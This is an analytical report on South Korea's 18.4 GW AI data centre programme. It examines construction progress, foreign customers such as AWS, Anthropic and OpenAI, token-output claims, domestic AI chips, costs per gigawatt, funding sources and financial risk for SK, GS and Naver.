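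SK also has an agreement with Nvidia that might fill some of the 4 GW. In July the two groups signed letters of intent for a partnership that includes a 2 GW "AI Cloud" in South Korea, starting with the AI factory planned for 2027, according to NVIDIA (2026). Letters of intent usually don't bind companies to carry out their plans.

It isn't clear where the 2 GW would go. SK Telecom has also described a 2 GW cluster in the south-east, so the two plans may be the same. A factory opening in 2027 would need a building that is nearly ready. Among SK's named sites, only Ulsan could provide one, though SK could use an existing data centre instead.

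Donghae was the first gigawatt-scale data centre to break ground, so SK cannot have started its gigawatt campuses in Honam, the central region, or Daegu and North Gyeongsang before 28 November. At Ulsan, SK allowed about 27 months between breaking ground and opening the first 41 MW. On the same schedule, a new campus would have to break ground by September 2027 to open any capacity before the end of 2029.

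GS hopes to be faster, opening 100 MW about 19 months after breaking ground. Even at that speed, work on a campus would have to start by May 2028. The government aims for construction to begin by the first half of 2028, which would be just early enough for a first 100 MW but far too late for several gigawatts.

### Gumi and Haenam don't count towards the target

Two other AI data centres broke ground in the second half of 2026, but they do not count towards the 18.4 GW.

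Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT-services company, began building an AI data centre at Gumi in North Gyeongsang on 2 November. It will start with 60 MW and can grow to 120 MW. The city approved the project in late August, and Samsung SDS aims to finish it by the end of 2028, according to Nam (2026), *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi*. The centre will serve Samsung companies and outside customers, with a focus on training AI for industrial robots.

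The Gumi data centre is part of Samsung's own investment plan for the south-east. Samsung SDS announced the project in January, five months before the government set its target. The centre is not part of the June allocation, although SK has promised 2 GW in the same region.

The other project is the National AI Computing Center at Haenam, on the south-west coast. The science ministry broke ground on 3 August, according to *South Korea Joins the Global GPU War* (Han, 2026). The centre is to have 15,000 advanced AI chips by 2028 for Korean companies and research institutions. A joint venture between public bodies and companies, led by Samsung SDS, will build and run it.

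The Haenam project is small but well prepared. It has a confirmed supply of 40 MW from local authorities and KEPCO, the state-controlled grid company, after a review of the effect on the power network. It also has a water supply and plans to reuse 95 per cent of the water. Some computing should be available from 2027, before the building is ready, because the operators will use an existing Samsung SDS data centre.

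This centre doesn't fit the allocation either. The only capacity listed for Honam is SK's 1 GW, and SK isn't among the named members of the joint venture. Naver's cloud company is a member, but the 1 GW Naver promised is in the centre of the country. The government could later decide to count both projects, but they would add only 100 MW at first, or 160 MW after Gumi's expansion.

### About 200 MW of 8,400 MW is under construction

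The table counts each phase-one megawatt once, at the most advanced stage that the companies or officials have reported. It uses the companies' own capacity figures, which may not all measure the same thing.

| Stage in early December 2026 | Capacity | Where | Share of 8,400 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 0 MW | None | 0% |
| Under construction | 203 MW | Ulsan 103, Donghae 100 | 2.4% |
| Permitted but not started | None reported | None | 0% |
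| Funded, no construction start reported | 200 MW | Sejong | 2.4% |
| Only announced | 7,997 MW | SK outside Ulsan 4,000, Donghae 2,300, Ulsan 897, Naver 800 | 95.2% |
| **Total** | **8,400 MW** | | **100%** |

The figure for capacity under construction depends heavily on how much of Donghae is counted. Including all 1.2 GW that GS launched in November would raise the total to 1,303 MW, or 16 per cent of phase one. GS has reported permits only for the first 100 MW. It may well be preparing ground for the later buildings, but it could still delay or shrink them if it lacks customers or power.

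Half of the 203 MW would exist without the June programme, because SK had already been building at Ulsan for ten months when the government announced it. The only construction started since then that counts towards the target is the first 100 MW at Donghae. Five months is a short time for projects of this size, so the small number reflects how early the programme is more than whether it is failing.

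All 10 GW of phase two is still at the announcement stage. The capacity under construction is 1.1 per cent of the full 18.4 GW.

The projects with definite dates would open as follows if none of them slips again:

| By the end of | Capacity open | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 96 MW | Sejong 55, Ulsan 41 |
| 2028 | 341 MW | Sejong 200, Donghae 100, Ulsan 41 |
| 2029 | 1,503 MW | Donghae 1,200, Sejong 200, Ulsan 103 |

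The 2027 figure would be higher if SK opens all 103 MW at Ulsan that year, and GS could finish a second block at Donghae before the end of 2028. The 2029 total is 18 per cent of phase one. Most of the remaining 6.9 GW would have to come from SK. GS now expects to open 1.2 GW of the 6.9 GW, half of Donghae, in 2030.

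## Who would use the data centres?

If companies build the full 18.4 GW, most of the users will have to be foreign, because South Korea's own demand for AI computing is still far smaller. So far only one foreign customer, Amazon Web Services, has a data centre under construction as part of the plan, with a capacity of 103 MW. The other deals are still at the stage of memoranda, letters of intent or talks.

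| Customer or partner | Where | Capacity | Form of agreement | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Ulsan, with SK | 103 MW | Partnership | Under construction, opening from 2027 |
| AWS | Other regions, with SK | "Gigawatt-scale" | Agreed or only discussed (accounts differ) | No site named |
| Anthropic | With SK Telecom | 1 GW | Memorandum of understanding | No site named |
| OpenAI | South-west, with SK | Probably 20 MW | Memorandum of understanding | Still in talks in September |
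| Nvidia (supplier) | With SK Telecom | Up to 2 GW | Letters of intent | First part planned for 2027 |
| Nvidia and Brookfield (investors) | Sejong, with Naver | 200 MW | Nvidia to invest, Brookfield's part non-binding | First 55 MW due in early 2027 |
| None named | Donghae, GS | 2.4 GW | None reported | First 100 MW under construction |

### What the foreign companies have agreed to

AWS and SK plan to offer services designed for AI in what they call the Ulsan AI Zone, according to The Asia Business Daily. SK has not named a customer for the other 900 MW it wants to build in Ulsan.

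Most of the other deals date from a summit in San Francisco on 24 July 2026, which President Lee attended. His policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, said afterwards that Korean and foreign companies had agreed to pursue investment in about 5 GW of data centres with roughly 2 million GPUs, according to The Korea Herald's *San Francisco visit turns Lee’s three flagship megaprojects into global investment*. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude AI models, accounts for 1 GW of this and Nvidia for up to 2 GW. The total reaches 5 GW only if AWS's expansion and Naver's long-term plan count for about 1 GW each. Some capacity may also be counted twice, since Anthropic could rent computers in a data centre that SK Telecom builds with Nvidia.

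Kim explained that the summit's headline figure of $950 billion was for chips, mainly memory that foreign companies would buy from Samsung and SK over five years. The figure is therefore a poor guide to demand for data centres.

Anthropic's agreement with SK Telecom is a memorandum that sets out a basic framework for cooperation (Nam and Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms*). Kim said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called South Korea "the best place at present" to build a data centre quickly, and that the company might go to 2 or even 3 GW. Amodei also stressed that this would depend on fast government approvals. These remarks come second-hand from an official promoting the programme, so they are stronger evidence that Anthropic is interested than that it has placed an order.

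It's unclear whether AWS has committed to expanding beyond Ulsan. The Korea Herald reported that SK Telecom and AWS had agreed to extend their partnership to other major hubs, but The Asia Business Daily's *SK to Launch USD 750 Billion AI Infrastructure Partnership* reported that they were only discussing it.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has been in talks for longer. It signed memoranda with Samsung and SK for the Stargate Korea project, which began in October 2025. In February 2026 South Jeolla Province (2026) expected construction of the OpenAI and SK data centre to start in the second half of the year. The province also gave a capacity of 20 MW for a "Global AI Data Center", which seems to be the same project. That would be a fiftieth of the 1 GW SK has promised for the south-west.

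On 9 September the head of OpenAI's Korean office, Kim Kyung-hoon, said that the Stargate Korea project was taking longer than expected and that it was too early to announce anything, according to 안 (2026), in *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려"*. He said OpenAI now needed a somewhat different kind of data centre from the one it had imagined a year earlier. Other tenants' needs could also change, since a customer that signs a memorandum in 2026 may want something different by the time the building opens in 2030.

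Nvidia's 2 GW deal differs in that Nvidia would supply the computers and SK Telecom would still need customers for them. In June, NVIDIA (2026) described the project as a cloud service for companies and industries across South Korea that might later expand to the rest of Asia. In the late-July announcement of the letters of intent, NVIDIA (2026) described it as a data centre to "serve global compute demand". The companies seem to have widened the intended market as the project grew from "gigawatt-scale" to 2 GW.

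Nvidia has its own reasons to encourage the project. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that Nvidia risks depending on a few very large American customers, most of which are designing their own chips. National AI projects give it more buyers. Nvidia gets paid when SK Telecom buys GPUs, whether or not anyone rents them, so its enthusiasm is weak evidence that there are tenants for the data centres.

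Naver says it plans to rent computing power at Sejong to young AI companies in South Korea and the United States, but it did not name any tenants. Nvidia is taking some of the risk by investing $1 billion. Nam and Lee report that Brookfield's agreement to provide up to $9 billion is non-binding, so the funding is less secure than Naver's announcement suggested.

### South Korea's own demand would fill a small part of phase one

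Large Korean companies have already planned their own AI computing. Samsung, SK and Hyundai Motor Group each planned to install up to 50,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Naver more than 60,000, according to NVIDIA's *Korea Joins AI Industrial Revolution*. In total, Nvidia has committed 260,000 GPUs to South Korea. At the 1.7 to 2 kW per GPU planned for Ulsan and Sejong, all 260,000 would need roughly 440 to 520 MW, or about 6 per cent of phase one.

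Korean demand will grow, but it would have to rise by about 50 per cent every year to fill 18.4 GW by 2035, even if all 260,000 GPUs were running today.

Korean companies that develop AI models use much less. The government is running a contest to produce a model that Korean organisations can train and operate without a foreign laboratory. For the first round, the government rented computing equal to about 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs and shared it among three of the five teams. One later entrant, Motif Technologies, had 768 newer GPUs, which drew under 2 MW, and fewer than 30 staff. It used the GPUs to train a model that Kan and colleagues call the best open-source model from outside China. They estimate the cost of the computing at about $15 million.

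Motif's low use of power partly reflects a lack of money. Judges eliminated the company from the contest in August, and Kan and colleagues think it may have to leave South Korea to find funding and computers. Cheaper computing within the country could therefore reveal demand that isn't in today's figures.

Worries about foreign suppliers could have the same effect. Kan and colleagues note that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5 model and delayed two of OpenAI's. A Korean bank or shipyard that relies on such models might pay more for one it could run in South Korea. Kan and colleagues still expect much of the new capacity to go to Anthropic or OpenAI. They see the benefit to South Korea as the option to switch to domestic models later.

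### SK Telecom's case for foreign demand

SK Telecom bases its plan on an expected shortage of data centres abroad. It cites a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey that worldwide demand will grow by 19 to 22 per cent a year, and that the United States alone will be about 15 GW short by 2030. SK Telecom argues that American companies will then look overseas, and that South Korea can offer them memory chips, steady power from nuclear and gas plants, and long experience of running chip factories that use electricity on a similar scale.

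The forecast American shortage is the same size as SK's planned 15 GW, but most of SK's capacity would open after 2030. To fill its first 5 GW with unmet American demand, SK would need to win a third of that demand. To fill the other 10 GW the same way, it would need the shortage to last well into the 2030s, which a forecast for 2030 can't show.

SK also has plenty of competition. OpenAI's Stargate project is planning 10 GW of data centres, and Meta is planning 5 GW on a single site (이, 2026, *AIDC 체급 키우는 韓… 기가와트급 글로벌 경쟁 돌입*). SK itself plans an AI data centre in Japan, according to a report published shortly before the mega projects were announced (Nam, 2026, *SK to build AI data center in Japan*). Japan is an obvious alternative for an American company that wants computers in north-east Asia.

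Korean memory is a weak reason to put a data centre in South Korea, since SK Hynix can ship its chips to Texas, but it does give SK bargaining power. SK's July deal with Nvidia covered both data centres and memory supply, and Kan and colleagues believe Nvidia has probably secured large volumes of memory at favourable prices.

Electricity is a stronger argument for building in South Korea, because it cannot be exported to data centres in Texas. Climate and energy minister Kim Sung-whan said that several American technology companies, including Nvidia, were interested in the country because its power supply is dependable, according to The Next Web's *South Korea’s AI boom could need 20 new nuclear reactors’ worth*. Amodei's reported comment about building quickly fits with this. The advantage will last only if the grid can supply the new sites as reliably as it does existing customers.

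One industry official told Digital Today that success would depend on whether SK Telecom could attract global companies and national projects instead of staying in the domestic market. SK's tenants can also only keep paying rent if their own customers pay for AI. Chey said in September that AI companies might invest huge sums and see little return, Lee reported in The Korea Times.

Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the presidential committee on AI strategy, said in a speech covered by iNews24 that South Korea had to secure data centres by 2029 to attract AI demand from the United States and elsewhere. Projects with definite dates add up to only about 1.5 GW by the end of 2029.

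### What does 400 trillion tokens per gigawatt mean?

Korean officials and companies often call these data centres "token factories", which take in electricity and data and produce tokens. Digital Today traces the idea to *Competing in the Age of AI*, a 2020 book in which the Harvard professors Marco Iansiti and Karim Lakhani wrote about the "AI factory". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later made the phrase popular. He presents tokens per watt as the measure of a good data centre, as Data Center Frontier reported in *Jensen Huang Maps the AI Factory Era at NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026). This measure is useful when power is scarce. It also suits Nvidia, which can sell each new generation of chips as a way to get more tokens from the same power.

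Han's account of the briefing gives no time period for science minister Bae's figure of up to 400 trillion tokens per gigawatt, but a likely one can be worked out from the number of GPUs.

SK expects its first 5 GW to hold 3 million GPUs, according to Yun (2026), in *1,000 Trillion Won and 3 Million GPUs*. That is 600,000 per gigawatt, against 500,000 at the density Naver plans for Sejong. Dividing 400 trillion tokens by the seconds in each period, and then by the number of GPUs, gives the speed each one would need:

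| If 400 trillion tokens is the output for | Tokens per second from 1 GW | Tokens per second from each GPU |
|---|---|---|
| An hour | 111 billion | 185,000–222,000 |
| A day | 4.6 billion | 7,700–9,300 |
| A month | 152 million | 250–300 |
| A year | 13 million | 21–25 |

A day is the most plausible period because it implies several thousand tokens per second, which is high but believable for a new GPU running an efficient model for many users at once. An hour would imply a rate far too high for general use, and a year would imply one much too low for a claim that begins with "up to". A month is possible if Bae had very large models in mind.

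A new token factory in Beijing is also evidence against reading 400 trillion tokens per gigawatt as an annual figure. The factory can produce 1.4 trillion tokens a day, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Token Factory Reaches Daily Capacity of 1.4 Trillion Tokens* (2026). It would need about 1.3 GW if a gigawatt produced 400 trillion tokens a year, but 3.5 MW if a gigawatt produced that many in a day.

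Even if the figure is daily, 400 trillion tokens is close to a best case. The largest models produce far fewer tokens per GPU, and real data centres don't run at full load all day. The total also depends on whether Bae counted the tokens a model reads, which take less computing than the ones it writes.

Yun's article estimates that the 5 GW would use 50 TWh a year, but a site that drew 5 GW continuously would use only 43.8 TWh. SK's 5 GW may therefore refer to the IT load alone, though the 50 TWh could also be a rough estimate.

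Bae wants South Korea to export tokens, and said at the launch of the AI Data Center Alliance in July that the country would supply them to the whole world (서, 2026, *AIDC는 지능 수출 공장"…정부·산업계, AI 데이터센터 국가전략산업화 시동*). SK Telecom aims to make the cheapest tokens in the world through economies of scale, according to a November report (안, 박 and 권, 2026, *SKT "한국서 가장 싼 AI 토큰 생산"…리벨리온 "토큰 수출국 목표*). That will be hard to achieve through size alone because American rivals are building on the same scale and buying many of the same chips.

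Ha also sees South Korea's undersea cables as a problem for exporting. He compared them to an unpaved road with one or two lanes, and said that too few cross the Pacific directly. This is probably less serious for text. At four bytes per token, 400 trillion tokens a day comes to about 150 gigabits per second, a small fraction of what one modern cable can carry. Video and training data need far more capacity, and robots overseas need to receive instructions with little delay.

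His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that little of the value will stay in the country if Korean companies mostly build data centres and rent them to large foreign firms. He would rather see them use Korean chips and models to produce specialised tokens for shipbuilding, car-making and other industries, because they could sell these tokens for more. Ha also wants smaller data centres near industrial estates to run robots, which need quick responses. Such sites would serve Korean users better than a few giant campuses, but would contribute less to the 18.4 GW target.

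### Cheap AI for the public

The third group of users is the public, to whom Bae promised affordable AI. The government's AI action plan for 2026 to 2028 also lists an "AI basic society" among its 12 strategic areas. SK Telecom's Chung Suk-geun said in November that getting South Koreans to use a lot of AI was one of the main reasons for the mega project. These are still hopes, and in June Bae did not say what the affordable AI service would cost, when it would start or which data centres would provide it.

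Capacity shouldn't limit how much South Koreans use AI. If each of the country's roughly 52 million people used 100,000 tokens a day, about the length of a novel, they would need 5.2 trillion tokens a day. If Bae's figure is per day, 13 MW could produce that. Models that need ten times as much computing per token would require 130 MW, slightly more than the first stage at Ulsan.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can use far more tokens. At a million tokens per person per day, the same calculation gives between 130 MW and 1.3 GW, or at most 7 per cent of the full target. Whether the public gets cheap AI will therefore depend mostly on who pays for it and on what terms.

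Ha has suggested that data centres give local schools, start-ups and research institutes cheap computing in return for state support. He also noted that data centres employ few people, so a region that hosts one may need some other benefit.

### Korean AI chips are still moving from trials to wider use

The government hopes to run part of the work on chips designed in South Korea. Han's June report names four companies that design them: FuriosaAI, Rebellions, DeepX and Mobilint. Their chips are neural processing units (NPUs), which are built specifically for AI calculations. The government wants to use them for inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. This is a sensible target because inference is expected to take up about two-thirds of the world's AI computing in 2026, according to a forecast by the consulting firm Deloitte cited in Digital Today.

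Rebellions has made the most progress on the mega project. On 9 November it signed a memorandum with SK Telecom and Nvidia to develop a system that combines its NPUs with Nvidia's GPUs. The chips would connect through NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's technology for linking other companies' chips to its own. According to 안 and colleagues, Rebellions' chief executive, Park Sung-hyun, said the company had spent a long time on trials with SK Telecom and the science ministry and now had to work out how to expand. Park decided against building everything alone. Joining Nvidia's platform should make Rebellions' chips easier to adopt, but it leaves the company dependent on a much larger competitor.

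FuriosaAI is one of the 12 companies that help lead the AI Data Center Alliance. 서 reports that the alliance's "demand" group is responsible for building and operating data centres, testing cloud services and creating large reference projects. This work could give Korean equipment makers their first big orders, but it does less to find users for the computing.

Kan and colleagues say that Rebellions and FuriosaAI are making some progress but remain behind Nvidia and its American rival AMD in the number of chips installed, the maturity of their software and how easily customers can buy their chips. The big orders reflect this, as SK Telecom's planned 2 GW and Naver's 200 MW would both use Nvidia systems. Kan and colleagues count the 2 GW as part of SK's first 5 GW. On that basis, about a quarter of phase one is already meant for Nvidia's chips.

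Ha wants the state to require data-centre operators to adopt Korean AI chips and servers in exchange for power, land and tax relief. A modest requirement could work in data centres that serve Korean users. It would be harder to impose on foreign tenants, who usually have firm preferences about hardware. AWS, for example, designs its own AI chip, Trainium. A strict rule could put off the customers that SK needs most.

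## What would it cost, and who would pay?

The full 18.4 GW would cost roughly 1,200 to 1,300 trillion won at the builders' own prices, and most of that would be spent on computers. By early December 2026 the companies had signed or planned funding for about 3 per cent of the total cost. SK, which has promised most of the capacity, wants customers to sign up before it builds and outside investors to pay for most of the construction.

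### An empty gigawatt costs 12.5 trillion won and a full one 50 to 70 trillion

Published costs per gigawatt differ more than fivefold, mainly because some leave out the computers. GS expects to spend 30 trillion won on the facilities for its 2.4 GW campus at Donghae, and says that GPUs, memory and other equipment could raise the total to as much as 120 trillion, as 장 reported. That is 12.5 trillion won per gigawatt for the buildings and their power and cooling systems, or up to 50 trillion with that equipment included.

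SK Telecom estimates that a typical gigawatt of data centre capacity costs about 70 trillion won. It attributes the high cost to high-performance computing equipment and rising memory prices, so its figure includes the computers. The government's figure of 550 trillion won for phase one works out at about 65 trillion won per gigawatt.

The budgets of three smaller projects provide a check on these estimates. The first stage at Ulsan has a budget of 7 trillion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT "Actively Considering Expansion of Investment Tax Credits"*. Naver's 200 MW project at Sejong has a budget of $10 billion. The National AI Computing Center at Haenam, which is not counted in the target, has a 40 MW power supply and, according to Digital Today, a budget of 2.5 trillion won.

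| Estimate | Amount in won | Capacity | Per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS, facilities only | 30 trillion | 2.4 GW | 12.5 trillion |
| GS, with equipment | Up to 120 trillion | 2.4 GW | 50 trillion |
| Haenam | 2.5 trillion | 40 MW | 63 trillion |
| Government, phase one | 550 trillion | 8.4 GW | 65 trillion |
| Naver at Sejong, at the 27 November exchange rate | 13.4 trillion | 200 MW | 67 trillion |
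| Ulsan, first stage | 7 trillion | 103 MW | 68 trillion |
| SK Telecom, typical site | 70 trillion | 1 GW | 70 trillion |

Apart from GS's, the estimates are close, at 63 to 70 trillion won per gigawatt. GS may be planning for fewer or cheaper processors. If SK's buildings also cost 12.5 trillion won per gigawatt, SK would have 57.5 trillion won per gigawatt left for equipment. It expects to install 600,000 GPUs per gigawatt, so it would spend about 96 million won on each, including memory and networking. At that price, GS's equipment budget would buy only about 390,000 GPUs per gigawatt.

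The two companies may also measure gigawatts differently. If GS is counting its grid connection, and 64 per cent of that power reaches the computers, as it does at Yongin and Hanam, its cost per gigawatt of computing would be about 78 trillion won, more than SK's. But SK may be counting grid connections too. In October, *SK텔레콤, 해외 5GW AIDC 추가 확보 나선다…아시아 AI 인프라 허브로* (박, 2026) described SK Telecom's planned gigawatts as receiving capacity, which is the power a site can draw from the grid.

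The government probably reached 550 trillion won by adding up the companies' own estimates. SK expects its first 5 GW to cost more than 350 trillion won, and GS's campus could cost 120 trillion. At the price of the Sejong project, Naver's gigawatt would cost $50 billion, or 77 trillion won at the June exchange rate. These figures add up to 547 trillion won. Naver published the Sejong budget only in July, so the close match may be partly luck.

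### The whole target costs more than the official total suggests

| Price per GW | Phase one (8.4 GW) | Full target (18.4 GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 trillion won (GS, facilities only) | 105 trillion | 230 trillion |
| 50 trillion won (GS, with equipment) | 420 trillion | 920 trillion |
| 65 trillion won (government, phase one) | 550 trillion | 1,205 trillion |
| 70 trillion won (SK Telecom) | 588 trillion | 1,288 trillion |

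If the official total is exactly 1,000 trillion won, it leaves only 45 trillion per gigawatt for phase two, almost a third less than for phase one. Officials may expect prices to fall, but they more likely chose a safely low round number. At SK's own price, its 15 GW alone would cost 1,050 trillion won.

At SK's price of 70 trillion won per gigawatt, the full target would cost $835 billion at the June exchange rate and $975 billion at the rate of 3 December. The dollar total rose because the won strengthened, but a stronger won should make the project cheaper for Korean builders, because Nvidia's chips are priced in dollars. If three-quarters of the cost is in dollars, the change in the exchange rate since June would cut the cost per gigawatt to about 62 trillion won. Higher memory prices could cancel out that saving.

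SK's first 5 GW of data centres would need 24 million modules of high-bandwidth memory, according to *SK to Invest 140 Trillion Won in Yeongnam* (Yun, 2026). Higher memory prices raise SK Telecom's costs, but they also raise the income of SK Hynix, the group's memory maker. GS and Naver have no memory business to offset the higher costs.

### 140 trillion won would not pay for 15 GW

Some English-language reports gave a much lower price for SK's plan. BTW Media wrote that SK Telecom would invest 140 trillion won ($91.5 billion) to reach 15 GW by 2035. That would be 9.3 trillion won per gigawatt, less than GS expects to pay for buildings without computers.

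SK Telecom's chief executive, Jung Jai-hun, gave the figure of 140 trillion won for the south-east alone in his speech on 3 July. That figure includes foreign investment, so SK Telecom never planned to pay even that sum by itself. The company's statement two days later doesn't mention it.

Reports of the same speech also disagree on how much capacity 350 trillion won would buy. 서 reported in iNews24 that Jung said 15 GW would need 300,000 GPUs and more than 350 trillion won. Yun gives 350 trillion won and 3 million GPUs for the first 5 GW. Yun's version must be right, since it matches SK Telecom's price exactly.

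### About 36 trillion won is in sight

| Project | Money | Who provides it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulsan, first 103 MW | 7 trillion won | AWS $4 billion, SK and others the rest | Under construction |
| Sejong, 200 MW | About 13.4 trillion won ($10 billion) | Brookfield up to $9 billion, Nvidia $1 billion | Brookfield deal signed by late October |
| SK Hyper | Up to 0.75 trillion won | SK Telecom | 0.33 trillion in 2026, the rest by 2030 |
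| Donghae, first 1.2 GW | 15 trillion won | GS 3 trillion, project loans 12 trillion | Planned |

Brookfield's funding offer to Naver was still non-binding in the summer. The two companies have since signed a financing agreement, which also meets Nvidia's condition for buying $1 billion of Naver shares, according to a KED Global report summarised in Baxtel's *GS AI Infra*.

GS's 15 trillion won is less certain. In September the company planned to put in 20 per cent itself and borrow the rest (김, 2026, *정유·발전 넘어 AI로···GS, 15조 데이터센터 승부수*). The budget also leaves out the computers, which could cost another 45 trillion won for the first 1.2 GW.

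The four items add up to about 36 trillion won, or 6.6 per cent of the official cost of phase one. Without GS's planned loans, the total is 24 trillion, or 4.4 per cent.

SK has also raised 3.08 trillion won for SK Horizon from a group led by the investment firms KKR and IMM. SK Horizon was split off from SK Broadband in August to run and expand SK's data centres and undersea cables. SK Telecom kept 51 per cent of the company, according to *SKT AIDC 전략, GSMA가 주목 …"AI 인프라 투자 좋은 사례"* (서, 2026). Some of the money may go into data centres that count towards the target, but SK Hyper is responsible for developing new ones. If the investors received the other 49 per cent, the deal valued SK Horizon at about 6.3 trillion won, less than a tenth of the cost of one new gigawatt.

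### How the companies plan to raise the rest

SK Telecom lists four sources of money: its own investment, strategic partners, long-term customer contracts and project finance. In project finance, a separate company borrows against the future income of a single data centre. If the project fails, the lenders can usually claim the data centre but not the parent company's other assets, so they want a reliable tenant with a long contract before they lend.

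Even with project finance, the builders and their partners have to provide the money that isn't borrowed. GS plans to fund a fifth of the cost of its facilities without borrowing. If lenders accepted the same share for the whole programme, including the computers, the builders and their partners would need about 260 trillion won of their own capital. SK's first 5 GW would need 70 trillion won.

SK Telecom can't supply a fifth of the cost itself. It earned 1.42 trillion won before interest, tax and depreciation in the first quarter of 2026, or about 5.7 trillion a year at that rate. A fifth of the cost of one gigawatt would take about two and a half years of those earnings, and a fifth of the cost of 5 GW would take more than twelve. SK Hynix is much richer, but it has its own chip plants to build. Outside investors will therefore have to provide most of SK's share capital as well as its loans.

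Customers could take on much of the cost by bringing their own computers. At Ulsan, AWS's $4 billion (5.3 to 6.2 trillion won at 2026 exchange rates) is at least three-quarters of the budget. GS seems to plan a similar arrangement. 박 (2026), in *GS건설, 데이터센터가 새 성장축···'동해 프로젝트' 수혜 기대*, described the 30 trillion won for facilities as GS's direct investment in a 120 trillion won project. That would leave tenants or partners to pay 90 trillion won for equipment. SK Telecom also wants to rent out GPUs, according to BTW Media. This could earn more per gigawatt, but SK or its partners would have to buy the GPUs.

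State funding is still mostly undecided. In July the Financial Services Commission, the financial regulator, was reviewing whether to support large AI data centres through the Public Growth Fund, according to W.Media's *South Korea launches public-private AI data center alliance* (2026). This support might resemble the fund's investment in Haenam, which its managers approved in April. The project company there started with 116 billion won of public money and 284 billion won of private money, and must raise the other 2.1 trillion won itself.

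Public money covers just under 5 per cent of Haenam's total cost. The same share of the cost of the full 18.4 GW would be about 60 trillion won. Haenam is meant for Korean companies and researchers, so the state might offer less to data centres that serve foreign companies.

Tax credits could add to this. In June 2025 a company could deduct only 1 per cent of its investment in data-centre facilities from its taxes, and the science ministry was considering a larger deduction for AI data centres. Each percentage point would be worth up to 13 trillion won across the full 18.4 GW if the computers qualified too. A credit would help a company with large taxable profits more than a new project company, which may make losses in its early years and needs the money before it opens.

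### Who loses if the customers don't come?

SK Telecom's chief financial officer, Park Jong-seok, told investors in August that the company's first principle was to secure customers and then build (안, 2026, *SKT의 AIDC 원칙 '고객 확보 후 구축'⋯"외부자금도 활용"*). SK Telecom would then look for financial investors to pay for construction. It plans to expand towards 5 GW only as customers appear.

On this plan, SK Telecom's loss would be fairly small if no customers signed. SK Hyper would have spent up to 0.75 trillion won on land and substations, and could probably sell some of them. The setback would be greater for the government, because most of its 18.4 GW target would not be built. The plan also makes the 2029 date harder to meet, because each site needs a customer before construction can start, and construction takes a long time.

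Customers may not sign until a site has power. SK Hyper's early spending is meant to solve this by getting the land and electricity ready first, but its budget may be too small to do that at many sites at once.

GS is taking more risk because it has started building without announcing a tenant. At its average price per megawatt, the facilities for the first 100 MW would cost about 1.25 trillion won. GS can limit its losses by waiting for a customer before it builds the next block. If the data centre stood empty, GS would first lose the money it put in, which is a fifth of the funding. The lenders would lose money only if the data centre's value fell by more than a fifth.

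Naver has shifted much of the funding to Brookfield and Nvidia, but it may still carry the risk, depending on the terms. If it has guaranteed to repay Brookfield, Naver would still bear the loss.

A long contract doesn't remove all the risk. A tenant could go bankrupt or leave after five or ten years, while the building and its loans might last for twenty. A contract with Amazon is safer than one with a young AI company that depends on raising new money every year. Taxpayers would share any losses on projects the growth fund had invested in, and electricity customers could be left paying for power stations the data centres no longer needed.

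### New processors every few years could cost more than the original project

A data-centre building can last for decades, but AI processors become outdated much sooner. The official total can't include replacement processors, because it is too low to cover even one full set at SK's prices.

GS's figures imply 37.5 trillion won of equipment per gigawatt. SK's imply 57.5 trillion won, assuming its buildings cost the same as GS's. The table spreads these costs over the life of the equipment, with no change in prices.

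| Life of the equipment | Yearly cost per GW, GS | Yearly cost per GW, SK | Yearly cost for 18.4 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 9.4 trillion won | 14.4 trillion won | 173–265 trillion won |
| 5 years | 7.5 trillion won | 11.5 trillion won | 138–212 trillion won |
| 6 years | 6.3 trillion won | 9.6 trillion won | 115–176 trillion won |

If the equipment lasts five years, a gigawatt of capacity that runs for 15 years needs three sets. At GS's prices, that gigawatt would cost 125 trillion won in total, two and a half times the initial 50 trillion. Equipment installed in 2029 would be due for replacement in 2034, a year before the target date. Replacing all of phase one's equipment would then cost another 315 trillion won, while SK was trying to pay for phase two.

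These figures are probably somewhat high, because some of the equipment, such as racks and cables, can stay in place, and owners can keep old processors running on less demanding work. New processors also produce more tokens from the same power, so replacing old ones may bring in extra income. But an owner that doesn't upgrade could lose customers to a rival with cheaper tokens.

If SK owned the processors in a one-gigawatt data centre and replaced them every five years, it would need about 12 trillion won a year to cover the equipment and a 20-year building, before paying for electricity, staff or interest. SK Telecom's AI data centres had revenue of 136.2 billion won in the second quarter of 2026, according to W.Media's *AI data centers push SK Telecom’s Q2 revenue to US$ 3.06 billion* (2026). That was almost double the figure a year earlier and equivalent to about 0.5 trillion won a year.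 One gigawatt would have to bring in 22 times as much, or about 70 per cent of SK Telecom's current total revenue.

If tenants owned the processors, they would face this cost instead. SK would earn much less per gigawatt, but would need to recover only the 12.5 trillion won for the buildings.

### Lenders and investors are calm about the small part SK is paying for

SK Telecom is one of five private non-financial companies in South Korea with the top AAA credit rating. NICE Investors Service, a Korean rating agency, expects the AI spending to have little effect on the company, according to *AI에 1.5조 투입하는 SK텔레콤…'AAA' 초우량 신용도 지킬까* (김, 2026). SK Telecom had 1.77 trillion won in cash at the end of March, and its spending on 5G networks is falling. It will also pay 420 billion of SK Hyper's 750 billion won only as the work requires.

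But NICE was assessing about 1.5 trillion won of spending, half for SK Hyper and half for an investment in SK Hynix's flash-memory business. The total is about 2 per cent of the cost of one gigawatt. NICE said it would watch for further AI investment, and 이데일리's *SK하이퍼 설립 비통신 투자 확대 예의주시* (2026) also reported a warning that spending outside the phone business could grow. NICE's assessment is good evidence that SK Telecom can afford to prepare sites, but little evidence of whether it could safely guarantee loans for 5 GW.

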